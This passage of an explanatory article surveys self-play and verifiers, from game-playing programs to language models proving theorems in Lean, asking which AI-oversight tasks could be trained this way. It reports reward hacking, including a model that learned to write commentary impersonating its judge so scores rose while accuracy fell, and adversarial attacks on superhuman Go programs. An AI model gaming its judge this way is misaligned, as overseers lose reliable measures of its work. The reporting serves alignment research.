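# Which alignment tasks have verifiers strong enough for self-play to exceed human performance

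## What are self-play and verifiers, and what would it mean to exceed humans?

Self-play trains an AI system by having it compete against itself or solve problems it sets itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each one, and adjusts its parameters to make highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Most other training methods depend on material from people, such as records of expert games or worked solutions. Self-play needs much less of this material because each gain in the system's skill also produces a harder opponent or a harder problem. It still needs a verifier, which is whatever determines during training whether an attempt succeeded.

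Verifiers matter especially in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Alignment researchers want AI systems to help check other AI systems, some of which may be too capable for people to check unaided. Self-play has produced superhuman players of board games. Whether it could produce superhuman overseers depends largely on whether oversight has a verifier comparable to the rules of chess, which determine the result of each game.

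### Symmetric self-play

In the symmetric form, a player meets copies or past versions of itself, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats as the core idea of the whole field. The standard example is AlphaZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind built for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It has one neural network, which takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, meaning an estimate of how the game will end. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, described the training. One round runs as follows:

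1. From the current position, the program simulates many continuations, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has seldom tried. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of move probabilities, π, to set beside the network's first guess, p.
2. The program picks a move using π. It does this for both sides until the game ends.
3. The rules score the final position: z is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
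4. An update shifts the network's value v towards the actual result z, and its first guess p towards the searched probabilities π.
5. The updated network plays the next games.

The update in step 4 reduces the quantity

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where the first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ small. No human game enters at any point.

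*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), a short essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains how AlphaZero's Go-playing predecessor could learn something new by playing itself. The network alone is a fairly weak player, but adding 1,600 steps of search makes it stronger. Training teaches the network to pick directly the moves that the search would have picked. Search on top of the improved network is then stronger again, and the cycle repeats.

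Christiano was interested in using the same cycle outside games. A model could break a question into parts, call itself on each part and combine the answers, and training could then teach it to give the combined answer at once. He hoped this might keep a well-intentioned system well-intentioned as it grew more capable, whereas maximising a reward function is risky when nobody can write down a reward that tracks what people care about. A commenter on the essay objected that a game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so the training signal always includes a result determined outside the network. A model that consults itself about an open question has no such result to learn from. A reply conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense. Although extra thinking makes a system's answers more considered, something else has to establish that they are right.

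### Asymmetric self-play

The asymmetric form gives the two sides different jobs. A proposer sets problems and a solver tries to solve them. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, introduced the scheme with a proposer, Alice, and a solver, Bob, who take turns controlling the same simulated body. Alice acts for a while and stops, and Bob must then undo or repeat what she did. Bob loses reward for each moment he takes. Alice's reward is

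$$R_A = \gamma \max(0,\; t_B - t_A)$$

where $t_A$ and $t_B$ are the times that Alice and Bob take and γ is a scaling constant. Alice therefore earns most from tasks that are quick for her and slow for Bob, and her best strategy is to find the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do. As Bob improves, the tasks get harder.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that, in small, deterministic environments, the process has a desirable end point, at which Bob can get from any state to any other by the quickest route. Until then, at least one of them can improve. If Alice earns reward on a task, Bob is slower at it than she is and can get faster. If Bob is slow at a task that Alice never sets, she can earn more reward by setting it.

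*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues, 2021), a robotics paper from OpenAI, gives a concrete example of a single round. The round starts with objects scattered on a simulated table. Alice moves a robot arm for a fixed number of steps, and the arrangement she leaves becomes the goal, so every goal is achievable. Bob gets a fresh copy of the original table and tries to reproduce her arrangement. The simulator measures how far each object is from its target position and angle. Bob earns 1 point for each object within a small tolerance and 5 more once all of them are in place. Alice earns 5 points if Bob fails and none if he succeeds, plus 1 point for setting a valid goal. Reinforcement learning then updates both players.

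That guarantee disappears when the proposer only writes a problem down. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) applies the scheme to language models, with one model writing questions on a given topic and another answering them. The first model can easily write a question that has no answer, and if it were rewarded whenever the solver failed, writing impossible questions would be the surest way to earn reward.

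*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The proposer reads a theorem that the solver has failed to prove and writes a simpler, related one. The solver makes eight attempts, and Lean marks each proof right or wrong. The proposer gets no reward if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. Otherwise, its reward is the solver's failure rate multiplied by a third model's score for how relevant and cleanly stated the theorem is. So even with a proof checker, the choice of which problems are worth setting depends partly on a model's judgment.

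### Verifiers, judges and reward hacking

Ground truth is whether an attempt actually succeeded, regardless of what any model or person believes. In chess, the verifier matches the ground truth because the rules define winning. In software, the two can differ, because a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tested.

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which the verifier is an automatic check of correctness. The model writes answers to a prompt, and a fixed function compares each answer with the known one or checks it against a stated constraint. A correct answer receives a fixed reward, and any other receives zero. By the end of 2025, RLVR had become a standard major stage in training language models, according to a year-end review by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025).

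Many tasks have no such check. For these, developers often use a judge's opinion as the verifier. The judge can be a person or a model, and if it is a model, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). RLAIF can score nearly anything, from the tone of a reply to the quality of a summary, but it rewards whatever the judge scores highly, including mistakes.

Reward hacking is raising the score by exploiting errors in the verifier instead of doing the task. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a clear case in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, and kept the correct answers out of training so they could use them to measure accuracy. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. The reward kept climbing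 while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to add commentary to its solutions that impersonated the judge, and 30 percent of the way through training it did this about 90 percent of the time. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. A fall in performance like this is called a collapse, while a plateau is when performance stops improving but does not fall.

Automatic verifiers reduce the problem but don't remove it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's main advantage but acknowledges one failure mode, in which answers pass the check without being correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training can favour these hacked answers over correct ones that earn the same reward, even though the pass-or-fail verifier never changes. It therefore makes more sense to compare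 verifiers by strength than to divide tasks into those with and without verifiers. Here, a strong verifier is based on ground truth, stays reliable when models are optimised against it, can score an unlimited supply of new tasks and measures what people want.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claimed that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He also made the stronger prediction that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He divided verifiability into five components: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and solutions can be ranked by degree instead of only passed or failed. Karpathy made a similar claim in a passage that Willison also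 quoted, emphasizing that a system must be able to practice by starting over, making many attempts and receiving a reward for them.

Wei argues that a task with these properties lets a network take many learning steps and get a lot of information from each. He cites as evidence that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and that most popular benchmarks are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Wei notes, a benchmark that is hard to verify is unlikely to become popular. The law is better treated as a rule of thumb with a plausible mechanism.

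Two of the properties also need care when the task is oversight. Wei defines the first, "objective truth," as agreement, but people can agree on something false. A check that closely tracks quality before training may also stop tracking it once a model trains against the check, as happened with DeepMind's judge.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark, and a good set of tests does the same for code. Safety researchers do this when they plant a flaw, such as a bug or a hidden goal, in a system so that they know what an inspector should find.

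### Measuring against a ceiling, and against people

Much of the research on oversight reports a number called performance gap recovered (PGR). Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined it for experiments at OpenAI in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising superhuman systems. In general form it is

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

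The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on ground truth. Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's score as the baseline, so a PGR of 0 meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 meant that it did as well as it would have if trained on ground truth.

Papers use different baselines, which can change the reported PGR a lot. Kenton and colleagues reported that adding a critic to argue against each solution recovered 45 percent of the gap. Their baseline was the same strong model after ordinary RLAIF, which scored 72.6 percent accuracy. Adding the critic raised this to 74.7 percent, and the ceiling was 77.3 percent. Burns and colleagues instead use the weak model's own performance as the baseline. The weak judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment scored 66.7 percent when solving the problems itself. Measured from that score, the critic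 method has a PGR of about 76 percent, and ordinary RLAIF, which counts as zero in the published figure, has a PGR of about 56 percent.

A high PGR also doesn't show how a system compares with people unless one of the scores used to calculate it came from people. "Better than humans" can mean at least three things. The lowest standard is beating the typical tester, the employee or contractor who would otherwise do the work. A higher standard is beating the best individual in the field, and the highest of the three is beating the best team, given as much time and the same tools as the AI system.

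Results often fall somewhere between these. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents at Anthropic look for better ways for a weak model to supervise a strong one. The agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97 after 800 combined hours. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. But two people could work at most 336 hours in that time, even without sleep, so the comparison doesn't show what a strong team could have done with 800.

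Being better than people at doing a task is also different from being better at judging it. In Wei's examples, a sudoku is slow to solve but trivial to check, the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to compute, and an essay full of factual claims may take longer to check than to write. Training a superhuman chess player requires no superhuman judge, because even a poor player can see who won. In oversight, though, judging is usually the skill one wants to train, and the verifier has to establish whether the judgments were right. Skill at judging also depends on whose work is under review. The judge in the DeepMind experiment was frozen, so its ability to solve problems never changed, but its verdicts grew less accurate as the solutions it reviewed grew more misleading.

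### The oversight tasks

Scalable oversight is the general name for methods that let a weaker supervisor evaluate a stronger system. The supervisor may be a person, or a weaker AI system as in Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. The work is still mostly experimental: *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Six tasks, some of them broader than scalable oversight proper, are candidates for self-play:

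- Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures before others do. An attack works or it doesn't, once somebody has defined what counts as a failure.
- Auditing means searching a model or its code for hidden problems. Planted flaws can supply the ground truth.
- Judging arguments means deciding which side is right when models disagree, including on questions that the judge could not answer alone.
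- Improving alignment methods means running experiments to find better training or oversight techniques, with a score such as PGR as the target.
- Forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events. The world eventually provides the answer, sometimes years later.
- Value judgment means deciding which action or outcome is better. People disagree about the answers, and philosophers disagree about whether there is any ground truth for a verifier to rest on.

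## In which games did self-play beat the best humans, and where did it fall short?

Games give self-play about the best verifier it is likely to have. The rules settle every result, nothing a player says can change it, and a computer can generate as many new matches as its owner will pay for. Games therefore meet three of the four conditions for a strong verifier. Only some games meet the fourth, that the score measures what people want, and this explains much of where self-play succeeded or fell short.

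### Competitive games

Backgammon was an early success. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that started with random play and learned from the outcomes of games against itself. Given only the positions of the checkers, it became about as good as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Adding hand-crafted inputs that encoded expert concepts brought it close to the best humans. Version 2.1 lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point over 40 games. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play. For 30 years they had answered certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting, which virtually disappeared from tournaments after the program's analysis favoured another move.

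AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, used no expert concepts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design trained to imitate expert games. The imitating network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

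AlphaGo Zero did not play a person in any of these matches. The evidence that it is superhuman comes from its results against other programs, such as its 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The evidence for AlphaZero is also indirect. Silver and colleagues tested it against the chess program Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any human, and it won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. Scientific American reported that in a later match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost six. It is usually reasonable to infer strength against humans from strength against programs, though Go later provided a striking exception.

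Poker adds hidden cards and, in its most popular form, more than two players. Brown and Sandholm (2019) built Pluribus for six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned a basic strategy through self-play, using about $144 of computing at cloud prices, and searched for improvements during each hand. In the main test, one copy of Pluribus played five professionals at a time, all of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. Over 10,000 hands, it won an average of 48 big blinds per thousand hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), with a standard error of 25. The size of its advantage is therefore uncertain, but Pluribus also came out ahead in a second experiment, in which one professional faced five copies.

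Complex video games required more help from people. A match of Dota 2, a team game, lasts about 45 minutes and requires about 20,000 decisions from the program. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI Five on a reward that included intermediate events such as collecting resources, because winning alone gave too little guidance. They also scripted some decisions and limited the game to 17 of its 117 characters. After ten months, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions. It then won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game.

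StarCraft II, a war game with an economy to manage, is the clearest example of a game where knowing exactly who won can be too little to learn from. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar on recordings of human games, then penalised it during self-play for straying from human behaviour. They explain that a player who has learned to fight with ground units will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, and is very unlikely to find by chance the thousands of steps needed to use aircraft well. In a simplified test, AlphaStar reached a rating of 1,540. A version without human data reached 149, while the game's easiest built-in opponent was rated 418. The final AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of rated human players, but this does not establish that it could beat the best.

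Stratego was the last of the classic board games in which programs overtook the best humans. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. DeepMind's DeepNash, announced in 2022, won 42 of 50 online games against humans, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and reached the top three of all time on one gaming platform. The best humans remained stronger until Ataraxos, described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025). Training it from scratch cost a few thousand dollars. It played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and lost only one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and the researchers paid him extra for each win, so he had the opportunity and a reason to look for weaknesses.

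Video game agents may also need intermediate rewards less than they once did. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game using only wins and losses as rewards. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players. Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft II, so this result does not show whether AlphaStar could now do without human recordings.

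| System | Game | Outcome signal | Human data | Result against humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon | Backgammon | Win or double win for either side | No games; hand-crafted inputs in the best versions | Near parity: lost by 1 point over 40 games |
| AlphaGo Zero | Go | Win or loss | None | Indirect: won 89–11 against a program that beat professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi, Go | Win, draw or loss | None | Indirect: beat leading programs in all three games |
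| Pluribus | Six-player poker | Chips won or lost | None | Won 48 big blinds per 1,000 hands against professionals |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, restricted | Winning plus intermediate rewards | No games; hand-designed rewards and scripts | Won 2–0 against the world champions |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II | Win or loss, plus rewards for following human strategies | Recorded games, used throughout training | Above 99.8 percent of ranked players |
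| DeepNash | Stratego | Win, draw or loss | None | Won 42 of 50 online games; below the very best |
| Ataraxos | Stratego | Win, draw or loss | None | 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss against a four-time world champion |
| Straka and colleagues' agent | Generals.io | Win or loss | None | Won 189–67 and 32–18 against the two strongest players |

### Why two-player zero-sum games favour self-play

Most of these successes came in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dota 2 counts as one because the five players on each team share a single goal. In such games, a player who becomes good enough against itself is safe against any opponent because of a property of equilibrium strategies.

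A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by switching alone. Let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's average winnings when the first player uses strategy $x$ and the second uses $y$. In a zero-sum game, the second player's winnings are $-u(x, y)$. A pair of strategies $(x^*, y^*)$ is an equilibrium if, for every alternative $x$ and $y$,

$$u(x, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y^*) \;\le\; u(x^*, y)$$

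The left-hand inequality means that the first player cannot gain by switching strategies, and the right-hand inequality means the same for the second player. The right-hand inequality also guarantees that a player using $x^*$ earns at least $u(x^*, y^*)$ against any opponent. If the players alternate sides, any advantage built into the rules cancels out, so a player with an equilibrium strategy for both sides cannot lose on average.

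Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. Brown and Sandholm point out that choosing each option a third of the time ties on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. In more complicated games, opponents make mistakes that worsen their results against an equilibrium strategy, so a player that only aims to be unbeatable usually wins too.

A second property that matters for comparing games is whether practice against copies prepares a program for unfamiliar opponents. Suppose two laboratories train programs separately and reach different equilibria. The first program's strategy secures at least the equilibrium value against any opponent, and the second program's strategy concedes at most that value, so when they play each other, the result must be exactly that value. Neither program does worse for having practiced only against copies of itself.

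Self-play can fail to reach an equilibrium because a player that only learns to beat its latest copy can go round in circles, as in moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Vinyals and colleagues measured this in StarCraft II by finding each agent's win rate against the past version of itself that it did worst against. Simple self-play averaged 46 percent, so the current agent often lost to an earlier version. Adding games against past versions, with more games against the ones that were hardest to beat, raised the average to 71 percent. The final AlphaStar also trained against agents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses.

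With three or more players, the guarantee disappears. A rival's change of strategy can hurt one player without helping the rival, because a third player may gain what the first loses. Also, if players compute equilibria separately, the strategies they choose may not form an equilibrium together. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many. If each player computes one alone and takes a place in it, their spots probably won't be evenly spaced.

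Pluribus won at six-player poker, although its algorithm is proven to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. Without such a proof for six players, Brown and Sandholm aimed instead to beat professionals consistently. Their result shows that self-play can work outside two-player zero-sum games, but experiments are needed to find out whether it will work in any particular one.

### Superhuman programs that lose to trained opponents

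Go is a two-player zero-sum game with an exact result, and Go programs have long been stronger than any human. But in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo, a leading program, when it was playing at superhuman strength. These opponents do not play Go well. In the best-known attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring, because KataGo does not detect the danger until too late.

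The same attack also beat other superhuman Go programs without being retrained. Human experts learned it by studying the games and could then consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help. By then, the developers had begun training KataGo against the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that the underlying vulnerability persisted.

An equilibrium strategy could not lose 97 percent of its games to any opponent, so KataGo was far from equilibrium, even though it beat every opponent that played in an ordinary way. Tesauro had explained decades earlier how this might happen. Backgammon's dice force a program into varied positions, he wrote, but in a game without chance, self-play may explore only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that appears to work because the only opponent shares it. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.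 KataGo's general strategy was very strong, but its blind spot had the same cause, since self-play rarely produced an opponent that would exploit it.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences:

- adding positions from the known attack to KataGo's training data;
- running repeated rounds in which an adversary searched for new attacks and KataGo learned to resist them;
- replacing KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a different design, in case the old design had caused the blind spot.

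Ring-based attacks still beat every defended program. A program could learn to resist the original attack and then lose to a newly trained variant. The second defence is the most informative because it is a form of self-play between an attacker and a defender, with a perfect verifier for both. Go should also suit such a defence, because the game is adversarial and becoming harder to exploit doesn't make a player weaker in ordinary games. Many other applications of machine learning have a trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance.

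These results call for some caution about the rest of the table, because a match against a champion measures strength only against the strategies that champion tries. AlphaStar's human opponents did not know whom they were facing, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not measure how easily people could exploit it over repeated games. In a note to their 2019 paper, Brown and Sandholm reported that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft II programs with experience, and suggested that the training methods had not guaranteed an equilibrium. Ataraxos passed a harder test because Niemeijer had 20 games to adapt, but one person searching for weaknesses over three weeks is still a much weaker test than an adversary trained to find them. This difference matters to overseers of AI systems because a system that is trying to avoid detection needs only one reliable blind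 spot.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command European powers and issue orders simultaneously. Nobody can win without cooperating, at least temporarily, but any ally may become an enemy. Most research before 2022 used the "no-press" version, in which players cannot negotiate and can signal their intentions only through their moves.

The first strong neural-network agents for Diplomacy learned by imitating people. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games and then used self-play to improve it. Both the imitation-only version and the self-play version beat the established rule-based programs.

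DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), trained without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which shows that the enormous number of possible moves was not an obstacle. In the seven-player game, one agent based on human data lost badly against six copies of DORA, but one copy of DORA did no better than an average player against six agents based on human data. Each kind of agent had learned a way of playing that worked among its own kind.

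The two experiments used the same rules and scoring, so the difference in results came from the other players. According to the paper, this happened because Diplomacy has many equilibria, some very unlike human play, and self-play had found one of these. The opponents in the seven-player tests were programs that imitated people, so the experiment is indirect evidence about how DORA would do against humans. Still, an agent that cannot read imitations of human signals seems unlikely to do better with real ones.

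Later agents kept the benefits of search and self-play while staying near human conventions. The method begins with a model τ that predicts what people would do, and then chooses a strategy π to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \tau)$$

where $u(\pi)$ is the expected score, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the strategy departs from the human model, and λ sets the price of departing. With λ at zero, the agent plays purely to win against the opponents it imagines. With λ very large, it simply imitates people. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes earlier work in which a penalty of this kind produced agents that predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did, while playing substantially better. It then builds the penalty into self-play training.

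Cicero, which Meta announced later in 2022, played the full game with written negotiation. It too combined planning with a model of human behaviour, and it depended on human games and messages throughout. Meta reported that it ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game in an anonymous online league, a strong result that falls short of beating the best humans.

### Hanabi

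Hanabi is a fully cooperative card game. Players build five stacks of cards, one per colour, in ascending order, for a maximum score of 25. Each player can see everyone's cards except their own and relies on a limited number of hints about colour or number. Good teams use hints to convey more than their literal content, so success depends on a shared understanding of what a hint implies.

Agents that train with copies of themselves quickly develop a shared understanding, but it can be arbitrary. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a pair that learns to treat the hint "blue" as an instruction to play the first card from the left. This works perfectly for the pair, but a human partner would reasonably take "blue" to mean that some of the cards are blue.

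Self-play agents can score worse even when paired with nearly identical programs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) reports that a self-play agent averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself, but 20.99 with agents that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the starting point for training. The rules, algorithm and reward were the same, so the three-point drop came from conventions that had formed differently by chance. In a zero-sum game, two separately trained equilibrium players would do as well against each other as against their own copies.

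Other-Play prevents some of these conventions from forming. During training, it randomly relabels the colours for one partner, so that what one agent sees as blue may be red to the other. Agents then can't rely on a rule that gives "blue" a special meaning, but they can still use a rule that works under any labelling, such as "a hint about a card means play that card". People played with both these agents and ordinary self-play agents, and the paper reports that agents good at playing with separately trained partners could also play with humans. The method only removes conventions that depend on interchangeable labels, and somebody has to know in advance which labels those are. Two conventions may both work under every relabelling and still be incompatible with each other.

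The alternative is to learn from human games, as in Diplomacy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested this in Hanabi with people who had not played with the agents before. The researchers recruited testers of varied skill and a group of experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Two agents built on human data scored higher with the testers than the experts did. In this sense, AI exceeded skilled humans at cooperating with strangers. However, advanced players rarely play the two-player version used in the test, and they usually play with people they know, so they can refine their strategies together between games. The agents' training data may also have resembled the testers' play more than the experts' own experience did.

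Self-play scores in Hanabi have kept rising. Ataraxos used the same approach that succeeded in Stratego to set new records for teams of two to five players, all copies of itself. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) states that self-play does not solve coordination with humans. It scores agents on their play with stand-ins for human partners, which the organisers trained on more than 100,000 human games. The organisers also released about 3,000 human games for others to use in developing agents.

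Testing with the stand-ins is cheaper and easier to repeat than recruiting people, but the stand-ins are only as good as the human games they are based on. Hanabi's verifier is therefore weaker when the goal is an agent that plays well with people. The score is still correct whoever is playing, but a self-play score isn't enough to show how well an agent plays with people. Measuring that requires either people or a model of them.

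## How far has self-play taken language models when a machine checks the answers?

Language models can practise writing programs and formal proofs without a human partner. A computer can run the program or check the proof, and the result doesn't depend on any conventions the model has picked up in training. These tasks are therefore the closest that language models come to a game like chess, where fixed rules decide the outcome. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and observed that self-improvement was strongest where the verifier was strongest. It ranked formal proof checkers as the strongest verifiers and a model's assessment of its own work as the weakest.

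### Setting and solving programming tasks

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model as both proposer and solver, without any problems written by people. Each task consists of a program, an input and the output that the program returns. The model practises three skills, each with a different part missing:

- In deduction, it sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
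- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it.
- In induction, it sees some inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that must also work on pairs it hasn't seen.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer reads a few earlier tasks and writes a new program with an input. A Python interpreter runs the program. The task is valid if the program finishes without an error, avoids a list of risky software packages and returns the same output twice. That output becomes the answer key, so the proposer doesn't need to supply the answer. Every valid task also has a solution, as in the robotics experiments where Alice had to reach each goal herself.

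The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses half a point for a wrong one, or a full point if the answer is in the wrong format. The proposer's reward depends on $\bar{r}$, the solver's average success rate on the task:

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The proposer therefore earns most from tasks that the solver can do, but only rarely.

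Training started from a single program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics benchmarks, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average was 1.8 points above that of the best comparison model, which had learned from human-selected problems, but several models trained on mathematics problems scored higher on mathematics. Larger models gained more from self-play, with a 14-billion-parameter model improving by 13.2 points and a 3-billion-parameter model by 5.7.

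Most of this benefit seems to have come from practising on checked tasks, with much less from learning to set better ones. *CompassPlay* (2026), a paper on better rewards for proposers, reran Absolute Zero with a model that still wrote its own tasks but was not trained to write them. The model averaged 55.0 percent on coding, against 56.9 percent with the full method and 46.6 percent before training. On mathematics it did as well as the full method. This variant ran only once.

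Software tests can miss errors, so *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) instead used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs in the language Rust. The proposer writes a specification, a mathematical description of the permitted inputs and the required result. The solver writes a program and a proof that it meets the specification for every permitted input. Verus never accepts a program that violates its specification, but it can reject a correct one. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained the solver on accepted programs and did not penalise rejected ones. The proposer received no reward. It read examples labelled with the solver's success rate and wrote a new specification at a requested difficulty.

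On a benchmark kept out of training, a 3-billion-parameter model trained by self-play solved 25.3 percent of problems at the first attempt, compared with 11.0 percent for a baseline given similar training without new problems. The paper's headline figure, a 9.6-fold improvement, comes from a different test, in which training began from the benchmark's own specifications. On that test, the self-play model scored 36.8 percent and the baseline 3.8 percent, but a model that had no such training and only saw examples in its prompt scored 6.5 percent. The 2.3-fold gain on unseen problems is therefore a better guide to what self-play added.

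### Self-play with the Lean proof checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof made reinforcement learning in Lean widely known in 2024, when it and a geometry program together reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Bailey and colleagues, AlphaProof could keep training while working on a problem, using practice problems from a fixed version of Google's Gemini model. Because the prover improved but the model writing the practice problems did not, AlphaProof is at most a partial case of self-play.

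In Self-Guided Self-Play, Bailey and colleagues trained both the proposer and the solver, and used a third model, the guide, to score the proposer's simplified theorems. They used 3,323 theorems, from grade-school to undergraduate level, after filtering out many that were easy or appeared false. All three models began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning in Lean.

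To estimate where training would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved at least once:

$$R_C = R_0 + (A - R_0)\,\frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$C$ is the number of outputs generated so far, $R_0$ is the starting solve rate, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ and $B$ set the position and steepness of the curve. The important quantity is $A$, the asymptotic solve rate, which the curve approaches but never passes. For Self-Guided Self-Play, $A$ was 67.1 percent, 7 percent above the best result for reinforcement learning on the original theorems alone. Self-play passed that method's estimated limit in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more theorems than the 671-billion-parameter version of the same prover did with four attempts at each.

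The comparison with the larger model overstates the small model's advantage. The small model had practised on these same theorems, generated 6.3 million outputs, and got credit for any theorem it solved at any point, while the large model made about 13,000 attempts in total. The experiment shows how much a small model can gain from long practice on a fixed set of problems, but not that it would be better than the large model at proving new theorems. The hardest theorems allow a more informative comparison, between self-play and reinforcement learning alone. Reinforcement learning alone failed to solve 1,346 of the theorems in 4 million generations. Self-play solved almost 10 percent of these, but it took 8 million generations.

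### Why proposers degenerate when the checker is sound

A checker that accepts only valid proofs leaves little for the solver to hack, because the solver is rewarded for proving the theorem. But the proposer is rewarded for theorems that the solver finds difficult but possible to prove, and Lean cannot check whether those theorems were worth proving.

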